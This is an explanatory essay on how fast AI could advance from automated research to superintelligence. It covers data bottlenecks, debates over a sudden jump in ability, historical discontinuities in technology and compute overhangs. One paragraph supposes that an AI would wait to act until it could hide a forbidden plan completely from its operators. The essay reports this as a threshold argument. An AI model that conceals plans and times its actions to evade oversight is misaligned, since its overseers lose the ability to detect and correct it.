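AI can write its own training text, known as synthetic data. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so AI can already produce enough text. Rewriting existing material helps models learn it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model often could not answer a question about a fact it had seen a hundred times in identical words. When the wording varied, the model could use the fact.

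But rewriting cannot add facts that nobody recorded. Villalobos and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own output produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text. Mixing in human writing reduces the damage.

Reinforcement learning has reduced the amount of additional human text developers need to make use of more compute. The developer gives a model a task, such as a maths problem or a program to write, and lets it make many attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that pass an automatic check. Because the model generates the training material itself, a developer can use extra chips to produce extra data. After a hundredfold jump in compute, a lab could use part of the increase to generate more attempts instead of finding ten times as much text.

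Training would still need suitable tasks. A model that always solves a problem, or never does, learns almost nothing from another attempt, so better models need harder problems. *A Stargate for Data* warns that labs are quickly running out of these as well. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training tasks for several leading developers. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, he says that some of this work requires experts at attacking AI systems, who are in limited supply, and that developers who rush get "slop".

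Automatic checks can also reward the wrong thing. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. By contrast, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could master chess in four hours of training because the rules of chess determine the result of every game. A sudden supply of new tasks would help most in mathematics and programming, where checks are fairly reliable, and much less in work whose success takes years to judge.

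### Private records, robots and laboratories

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media posts and private messages each amount to about a quadrillion tokens. Adding both to the indexed web would delay the shortage of training data by only about a year and a half. Training on them would also seriously violate users' privacy, the quality is probably low, and rival companies control the different collections.

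Workplace records are more promising because they can teach skills that the public web barely covers. Forethought imagines a thousand people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras. Within four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in every job. But according to Transformer, such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly.

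Employers may also refuse to share records that give them a competitive advantage. Forethought suggests that an AI company could train a separate model for each employer and promise not to use its records elsewhere, although these models would learn more slowly than they would from pooled data. *A Stargate for Data* estimates spending on outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year and forecasts more than $100 billion by 2030. It also suggests that China's government could organise national data collection, which would be a data shock in the full sense.

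Collecting data from the physical world is slower. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, while the robotaxi company Waymo needed far more driving data. Self-driving cars took decades to develop partly because engineers had to keep each round of testing safe. A robot gathers experience no faster than it can move, so a sudden jump in this kind of data would require suddenly having many more robots.

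Laboratories already produce huge amounts of data. Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast that genomics alone would generate between 2 and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. But nobody knows how much of that data would help a language model with anything outside genomics. Learning which medicines slow ageing could take decades of trials, no matter how much other biological data a model had.

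### Learning more from each example

Better sample efficiency, meaning that a model learns more from each example, would make existing data more useful. A person can learn a subject from one textbook, while a language model may need the equivalent of hundreds. If a new method cut the amount of text needed by a factor of ten, a model could learn as much from 300 trillion tokens as it would now from 3,000 trillion. By the Chinchilla rule, that would be enough for a training run with a hundred times as much compute. If the method also needed little compute, developers could train more capable models on existing chips.

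Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, but Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. Models already learn more efficiently from material in the prompt than from training, though this kind of learning still has serious weaknesses. Reed sees a more basic problem, which is that the relevant records do not exist for most tasks he cares about, so a model could not learn from them however efficient it was.

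### Bostrom's content overhang

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that an AI with human-level understanding that could read extremely fast might absorb the whole internet and quickly become much more capable. This is a content overhang, in which the books and web pages already exist and the only obstacle is that the AI cannot yet understand them.

A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why such an AI would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Another replied that systems below some threshold might be unable to read, but conceded that the sudden ability to read would then need an explanation.

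Language models have since developed much as the objection predicted. Developers trained them on most of the useful public web long before the models could do all the work of a skilled person. A smaller overhang could remain in private archives, or in public text that current models learn from inefficiently. If models became much more sample-efficient, they could learn what remains quite suddenly. But another participant noted that people learn mainly through practice and setbacks, which reading cannot replace.

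### How much software progress is really better data

If better data explains much of past software progress, then some gains attributed to algorithms in the formula for effective compute depend on a supply of good examples. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience in the field that better data has had far more effect than most recent changes to model design. Epoch AI supports taking this view seriously by noting that if software became ten times more efficient each year, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 would be roughly a millionfold, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

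*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested the idea directly. It took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Using the latest of both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold improvement that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

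The experiment may overstate the importance of data at the largest scale. Small models have little capacity, so poor text degrades them more than large ones. Many design improvements are also meant to make very large training runs possible, and a small experiment cannot measure that benefit. The experiment also provides no evidence about reinforcement learning or expert demonstrations, because its datasets were mostly different selections from the same web archive.

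Other comparisons support this. *Physics of Language Models* reports that in Nvidia's tests with equal compute, models trained on three well-known web collections scored between 53.2 and 60.1 on average, a spread larger than the gain from the new design feature the researchers were studying. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs 600 times less to train. He guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8, cheaper hardware 6, better learning algorithms 5, and engineering optimisations 2.5. His guesses suggest that data mattered at least as much as any other single factor.

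For takeoff, where better data comes from matters as much as how much progress it accounts for. Developers have mostly improved their data by filtering human writing, paying experts for demonstrations, or building tasks from existing human-made software. Forethought calls the best data that developers can easily obtain this way the "human-quality ceiling". Above it, AI has to construct better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem at length and then training on the result. If much past progress came from raising data quality towards this ceiling, forecasts that extend the same rate of software progress beyond AGI are too fast. But AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes that automated researchers could test many of these data improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results.

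### Whether missing data would slow the last stretch to superintelligence

Reed argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. He says models become good at what they can practise, but for most kinds of work they have only descriptions. Programmers put their code online, while people who negotiate treaties or raise money for companies mostly leave articles and advice. He compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

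He doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because an AI that does not understand a task cannot tell whether success in a simulation would count as success in reality. Some information, such as what customers will choose, does not exist until they choose. AI companies would therefore have to deploy their systems throughout the economy and learn from the results.

Reed told Transformer that AI research has the same problem. It relies on tacit skills that people have never fully written down, such as judging which experiments are worth running or keeping a huge computing cluster working. It also depends on the results of studies that nobody has run yet. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed expects that developers would need months of recordings, would fail at first to use them, and would need more time to learn how. He thinks such delays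 could add several years to takeoff.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats AI research as a special case because it supplies its own fast feedback. An AI can change a training method, run it and measure whether the new model is better. Feedback is slower and less reliable in biology and many other fields. Forethought adds that AI companies can watch their systems fail at research and create new training tasks to correct the failures. They can also reuse the same data across many experiments, so more research does not require proportionally more data.

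In Forethought's account, automated researchers would use this advantage to develop a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person's, and then apply it to other work. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both games. Engineers designed the Transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robot control.

Reed questions whether AI researchers could recognise a good general learning method without real problems to test it on. Forethought proposes developing methods on some computer tasks, such as programming, and testing them on very different ones, such as using accounting software or playing a video game. Success on those tests would be good evidence that a method works for office work, but weaker evidence that it works in a factory or laboratory.

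Forethought accepts that data would slow an intelligence explosion. Besides the human-quality ceiling, it expects a "paradigm tax", meaning that when AI invents a new technique, its successors have no textbooks, tutorials or old programs to learn it from. It would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It also argues that progress would still accelerate, because the handicap is about the same at every step. Suppose successive improvements would otherwise take 12, six and three months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, nine and four and a half months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. But if the handicap grew, so that the steps took 1.5, three and six times as long, each would last 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Nobody has evidence about how hard it is to keep producing data further and further above human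 level, so the constant handicap is largely an assumption.

Reed and Forethought both measure from the point when AI can automate AI research, which could happen well before AGI. By the time AGI exists, developers must already have found enough examples of nearly all cognitive work, or a way to do without them. Much of Reed's delay would therefore lengthen the timeline to AGI. A sudden release of workplace records could bring AGI sooner by removing some of that delay, but it would do less to shorten the takeoff interval, because records of human work contain few examples of superhuman work. A new way to check answers automatically in fields such as law or medicine could help both before and after AGI, because AI could keep learning from its successes after surpassing the best human experts.

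## Whether more input produces a sudden jump in ability

The calculations above assume that ability rises steadily as developers add compute and data. But there might be a threshold beyond which a slightly better system can do vastly more. A shock that pushed a system past that threshold would have a much larger effect than its size suggests.

Even when progress is otherwise steady, a shock can shorten takeoff if it comes at the right moment. Suppose superintelligence needs a hundred times as much effective compute as AGI. At the fifteenfold rate, that gap would normally take 1.7 years to close. If a hundredfold shock arrives when developers are a factor of three short of AGI, it carries them past AGI and leaves them a factor of three short of superintelligence, which is about five months of growth. If it arrives when they are a factor of a thousand short of AGI, they still need tenfold growth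 to reach AGI, and getting from there to superintelligence still takes 1.7 years. People who expect a jump think the real gap might be much smaller than a hundredfold, in which case even a small shock could cover it.

### The debates with Hanson and Christiano

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a blog. By Astral Codex Ten's account, Hanson expected AI to change the world much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions had, through many inventions over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers built human-like AI, more compute and the AI's own work would take it to superintelligence in a few hours to a few years. Hanson also thought the first such AIs would be human brains copied onto computers. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, so his side is less relevant now.

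Christiano revived the gradual view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky answered it point by point in 2021, and the two then argued directly. Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky thinks events since 2008 have refuted Hanson, and he cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and the wide range of tasks the language model GPT-3 could do.

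### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky thinks AI developers may be missing an idea that makes everything else work. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that a system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs is not 95 percent as capable as the finished one. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in Go. He says historians can always find a precursor afterwards, but it may have had no noticeable effect on the world.

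Yudkowsky's favourite example is the step from ape to human. He reckons that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10 percent of the human impact on the environment. Astral Codex Ten adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Human brains evolved for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet they can also design nuclear power stations. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can make a mind far more general.

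Astral Codex Ten rightly calls a comparison between the timelines of human evolution and AI research forced, since nothing suggests that the two pass through their stages in proportion. In this comparison, humans evolved from their common ancestor with chimpanzees in about seven million years, or 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, is one year.

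An AI could also grow much faster than a brain. Once it works, its developers can make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips. Yudkowsky imagines a company that gets an exciting result from a modest system and immediately puts ten or a hundred times the compute into it. In this scenario, the discovery causes the jump in compute, so the extra compute arrives when it has the greatest effect.

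Yudkowsky also argues that a small improvement can have a huge effect at certain thresholds. In a nuclear pile, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each split causes 0.999 further splits on average, the reaction halves about every 690 generations and dies out, but at 1.001 it doubles about every 690 generations and keeps growing. He expects AI that improves itself to have a similar threshold.

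Other thresholds depend on the AI's surroundings. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of a forbidden plan from its operators would probably get caught, so it would have a reason to wait until it could hide the whole plan. A slight improvement in its skill at concealment could therefore make a system that had seemed harmless suddenly dangerous.

### Christiano's case for continuity

Christiano mainly argues that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, a competitor will have built a slightly worse one that already matters a great deal. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform it, because the owner would earn enormous profits for those six months. The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. If one system could reach superintelligence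 in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier system would have reached superintelligence first.

Christiano accepts that jumps happen where few people have tried hard. He thinks Go programs improved quickly because the work moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that even this jump was worth only a few years of ordinary progress. In a follow-up, "Yudkowsky and Christiano", he says Yudkowsky still overestimates the size of the jump, and asks whether neural networks would produce a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs' strength.

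Christiano expected AI to be a crowded and expensive field long before it became truly powerful. In 2021 he put spending at about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he imagined trillions later. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending on AI chips and data centres approached $1 trillion a year in 2026, so Christiano has been closer to the truth on this point.

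But Christiano's argument is weakest when there is a sudden shock, because competitors fill in the intermediate steps only if they have time to build and sell the intermediate systems. He says his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending to date rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day change their minds.

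On apes and humans, Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for life as chimpanzees, not for scientific ability, so there may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at technology but that selection didn't favor. AI companies do look for such changes. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but few companies would make the mistake of going without one.

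Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows such designs exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI researchers could find one too. He admits that current training methods, which learn shallow patterns across a huge range of subjects, might follow a smoother path than evolution did. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the ape example should not carry much weight. It shows that a jump is possible, but because evolution wasn't selecting for technology, the example is a poor guide to how often a competitive industry would produce one.

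They also disagree about what would happen after the first general AI. Christiano thinks the first general AIs will be weak, because developers will accept a slow or expensive system if it is general enough to be useful. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but does not see why it would then take five years to reach something dramatic if somebody gave the weak system a hundred times more compute. In 2021, neither had a measurement of how much a weak general AI would gain from scale.

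Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano predicted that the value of Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would start below $10 million a year and double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that someone who allows for any path until the last moment cannot claim credit when events turn out jumpy. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky proposed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, as a counterexample to Christiano's view of modern AI. However, he struggled to find out how many frames its predecessor, MuZero, would have needed.

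### How often technologies have jumped

The researchers behind AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in past technologies. They measured each one by how many years early the progress came:

size of jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ past progress per year − years since the old record

Suppose a technology has been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years, so the jump is 95 years. Where past growth was exponential, the researchers compared the record with an exponential trend instead.

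They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge lengths to particle accelerators. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of at least ten years and 15 contained one of at least a hundred, although many of these came from trends too short or irregular to be sure. Ten events produced a jump of over a hundred years that the researchers considered clear:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
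- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon of the First World War
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a high-temperature superconductor discovered in 1987

About a third of the trends in the AI Impacts study had at least one large, clear jump. That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a stricter study confirmed a third of those, the share would be 8 percent. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the average trend in the AI Impacts study had about one such jump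 per thousand years, but that these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress.

For example, in the roughly one thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, an increase of another 11 doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years, using more detailed data.

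The jump disappears when measured by cost. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. These figures are rough, and the TNT figure excludes the rest of the conventional bomb. But they fit Christiano's expectation that progress is smoother in cost-effectiveness than in a single physical property.

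Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison is about a single pile of uranium going from nearly inert to violently reactive as somebody adds material, not about the leap in the power of bombs. That leap happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with no energy source in between. Even if bombs had grown steadily more powerful from the discovery of fission in 1938 until 1945, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The history of bombs therefore does little to support a jump in AI, though a self-improving system might still have a critical point, as a uranium pile does.

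The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, is a better example of an ability that suddenly becomes useful. The aeroplane crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this progress did not affect the record until they could fly the 1,600 miles, and then all of it counted at once. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' 1903 machine would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it could have made the crossing. Similarly, an AI that could do every part of a research project except one might complete no projects on its own until it mastered the last part, and then complete them much faster than people.

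Jumps were most common in features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress each, compared with 0.7 for the rest. The Paris Gun could fire a shell about 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous record of around one mile, but the shell was small and the gun could barely hit anything smaller than a city. This pattern again fits the view of Christiano, who expects fewer jumps in what people care about most. Grace has not directly tested whether a trend jumps less when people work harder on it.

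The two AI trends in the study contained no jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a four-year lead in 2008 stood out to Grace. That partly answers Christiano's question about chess, although neural networks were only beginning to enter the strongest programs when the data ended. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend covered only two years.

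However, a ten-year threshold is far too high for today's AI. If a new model suddenly lengthened METR's time horizon a hundredfold, from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take two and a half working weeks, the jump would equal less than four years of progress at the past doubling time of seven months. AI Impacts would not have counted it. The study shows that jumps of a century are rare, but a jump of three or four years could take AI from human level to well beyond it.

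Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the pattern holds for AI, a sudden advance would be a warning that faster progress may follow. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

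### What recent AI progress looks like

AI progress recently changed pace in this way. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. By AI Impacts' formula, a year at the faster pace counts as a jump of only 1.3 years. So one new idea more than doubled the speed of progress, but the scores still rose in a fairly straight line.

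Ord allows that METR's time horizon may be growing faster than exponentially, but the test is becoming less able to measure this growth because its longest tasks take a person 16 hours. METR warns against using the current version to estimate time horizons longer than that, so if a jump happened now, the test might not show how large it was.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive puzzles, have risen much more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and leading AI models scored under 1 percent, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same set-up. It scored 100 percent on a set-up adapted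 for OpenAI's models, but that result isn't comparable with Claude's. Both Astra scores come from ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

A rise from under 1 percent to 79 percent in eight months is fast, but it is hard to say whether it was a jump, because the test was new and there was no earlier trend to compare it with. Models that scored close to zero in March may have been very close to solving the puzzles or very far from it. It is also unclear from the scores how much of the gain came from compute, since developers were changing their training methods at the same time.

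The best evidence about compute alone is Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of models trained at several sizes. Their estimate implies that a sudden hundredfold increase in compute would make the time horizon about eight times as long. They found no sign of a threshold, but the models they tested were well below human level, and Yudkowsky expects the jump to come later.

### Why the same progress can look smooth or explosive

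Chess ratings show how much depends on the scale. Researchers rate programs with the Elo system, in which a difference in rating corresponds to odds of winning:

odds of winning = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

Suppose a chess program's rating starts 800 points below a fixed opponent's and rises by 100 points every year. The rating grows linearly, but the program's odds of winning multiply by ten every four years. Ord points out that researchers who describe chess progress as merely linear could just as well call it exponential. Ignoring draws, the program wins 1 percent of games at the start, 9 percent after four years, 50 percent after eight and 91 percent after 12. Someone who watched only the results would see almost no improvement for four years, then a rapid rise, then a plateau.

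Astral Codex Ten uses a similar example to explain Yudkowsky's doubts about smooth historical trends. In the example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Its makers publish a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is constant throughout, but nobody could have confirmed that at the time without knowing the right scale.

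The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher expects progress to follow. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Grace finds that the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship sizes did not keep following it, and apparently no one built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

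An AI's reliability can go to infinity on one scale while it levels off on another. In Ord's comparison, the average time between failures grows without limit as the percentage of tasks an AI gets right approaches 100. An infinite METR time horizon would mean only that an AI never failed at the kinds of computer tasks in the test. The AI might still be worse than a person at learning from experience or having original ideas.

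If failures come at random at a constant rate, the chance of finishing a task without one is

chance of success = e^(−length of task ÷ average time between failures)

The table applies this to a one-hour task and to a project that takes a month, or 160 working hours.

| Average time between failures | Success on a one-hour task | Success on a month-long project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% | practically 0% |
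| 10 hours | 90% | practically 0% |
| 100 hours | 99% | 20% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% | 85% |

Each row is the same tenfold improvement. Most of the visible progress on the short task comes early, and the last two steps seem to add little, while the long project shows no visible progress until the third row. Real AIs can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true figures would differ, but long projects would still be more sensitive than short ones to small improvements in reliability.

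A sudden increase in compute could therefore look like a jump in ability even if ability responds to compute as smoothly as Whitfill and colleagues found. Suppose an AI fails once every 20 hours on average, and a hundredfold increase in compute makes the time between failures eight times as long. Its success rate would rise from 95 to 99 percent on one-hour tasks and from 0.03 to 37 percent on month-long projects.

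## Does unused compute make the later jump bigger?

A sudden increase in compute could come from unused existing chips as well as new ones. People call such a reserve a compute overhang, but the term causes confusion. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the most common definition among its author's friends was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. This definition isn't useful, because with good enough algorithms a small amount of hardware would be enough.

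Overhang has two narrower meanings that matter for takeoff. A training overhang means that labs could immediately train a far larger model, which could bring AGI sooner or take a lab well past it. A runtime overhang means that there are enough chips to run a great many copies of AGI as soon as it exists, and to do even more as its algorithms improve. This kind of overhang mainly matters after AGI arrives.

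Demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), so there can't be many idle AI chips. But a company could still quickly increase the compute it uses for AI research by reassigning chips that now answer customers' questions.

### Room to train a larger model

Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most of any training run Epoch AI knows of. The largest AI data centre it lists, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If training used 40 percent of that, the site could repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks, and a 100-day run would use about five times as much compute as Grok 4 did.

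Effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so a fivefold jump equals seven months of growth. The figure is smaller if a lab has already trained a bigger model in secret, and larger if a lab can combine several sites. Today's training overhang is therefore modest, unless a lab takes over chips that others are using. A long cap on training could make it much larger.

### How many AI researchers could existing chips run?

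Chan and colleagues estimate the runtime overhang by dividing the text a developer's chips can generate in a day by the text an AI produces in one researcher's working day:

AI researchers = 10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7

Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10^13 tokens a day with the chips it has for running models. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models generated half a million tokens on average in attempts of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

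The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI averaged two ways of counting. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that work requiring more context and judgment could take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens a day. The table divides the same 10^13 tokens by each of these figures.

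| Basis for a day's work | Tokens per day | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 42 million |
| RE-Bench attempts | 500,000 | 20 million |
| METR software tasks | 0.8–8 million | 1.3–12.5 million |
| Harder, less routine work | 10–100 million | 100,000–1 million |

Milkweed's *Compute as People* instead estimates how much chip time it takes to match human labour. On tasks that models can already do, half an hour on an H100 produces about an hour's worth of expert work, so a chip running all day does the work of six people on eight-hour shifts. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models in late 2025, which would do the work of 2.9 million people. This isn't fully independent evidence, because Milkweed also uses RE-Bench.

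All these estimates assume that AGI will need about as much compute to run as current models. If it needs a hundred times more, 20 million researchers become 200,000. The RE-Bench figure also counts an attempt of up to eight hours as a researcher's day, whether or not the result was as good as a researcher's. A workforce in the millions is plausible, but the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Even 20 million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster if they all had to wait for the same experiments.

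The chips that train a model can also run it afterwards. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one. A cluster that trains a model on 100 trillion tokens in 100 days could then generate three trillion tokens a day at the same efficiency, enough for six million researchers by the RE-Bench figure. In practice it would generate fewer tokens, because chips are harder to use fully when generating text than when training.

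The number of copies a cluster can run grows more slowly than the cluster itself. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with a hundred times the training compute should train a model ten times as large, so the cluster can run only ten times as many copies. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that the overhang still grows with every generation of models, and gives the example of GPT-4, which probably took about 10,000 chips to train but can run on about eight.

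Customers' chips could also be used to run AGIs. A participant in the discussion of *Counting AGIs* argues that AGIs would be running on most of the world's compute within months, whichever company trained the first one, unless its owner refused to let it run on other people's servers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 one company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on only 6 percent of its compute, assuming large gains in algorithms first.

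### Altman's argument for reaching AGI sooner

If chips keep accumulating, an AGI that arrives later will have more of them to run on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument to defend moving quickly. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination, and that shorter timelines seemed more likely to lead to "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute ...". He also thought shorter timelines would make coordination easier.

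*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) reconstructs Altman's full argument. Hadshar and Lintz did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the conclusion. They concede that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be even better, so Altman's case depends on a slow takeoff being less likely if the wait is long. They give two main reasons to think it is. In 2023 only a handful of labs were at the front, all of them Western and most of them worried about the risks, so they could agree to slow down more easily than a larger and more varied group could. The compute overhang was also plausibly small compared with what it might become if chip technology improved suddenly, investment rose sharply, or a moratorium kept labs from using the chips they had.

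The argument also assumes that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to dangers they can see, and the public can get used to the technology. On this view, a leading lab should use up any overhang as it appears, even though AGI would then arrive sooner.

Altman was right that waiting adds chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Epoch AI also reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If that capacity keeps growing at the same rate and each copy of an AGI needs a fixed amount of it, a one-year delay would allow 4.6 times as many copies to run on the first day, and a delay of a year and a half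 would allow about ten times as many.

### What is wrong with the argument

Altman's claim assumes that AGI comes sooner for some reason other than a sudden increase in the supply of chips. If that increase is the reason, the early AGI has more hardware to run on. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* makes this objection to Altman's plans to expand chip production. In a later comment, its author adds that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

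OpenAI could answer that it uses its chips as they arrive, so none pile up. That is a fair reply about a training overhang, since a lab that always trains the largest model it can has no room for a sudden jump. But the runtime overhang remains, because the chips can still be used to run AGI, however busy they were before.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the whole approach. It imagines an AI that needs so much of the world's computing power that no spare chips exist. This AI might still discover better algorithms and chip designs, and soon the same hardware could run a thousand smarter AIs at thousands of times human speed. If training needed all the chips, they could run copies of the AI as soon as training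 finished.

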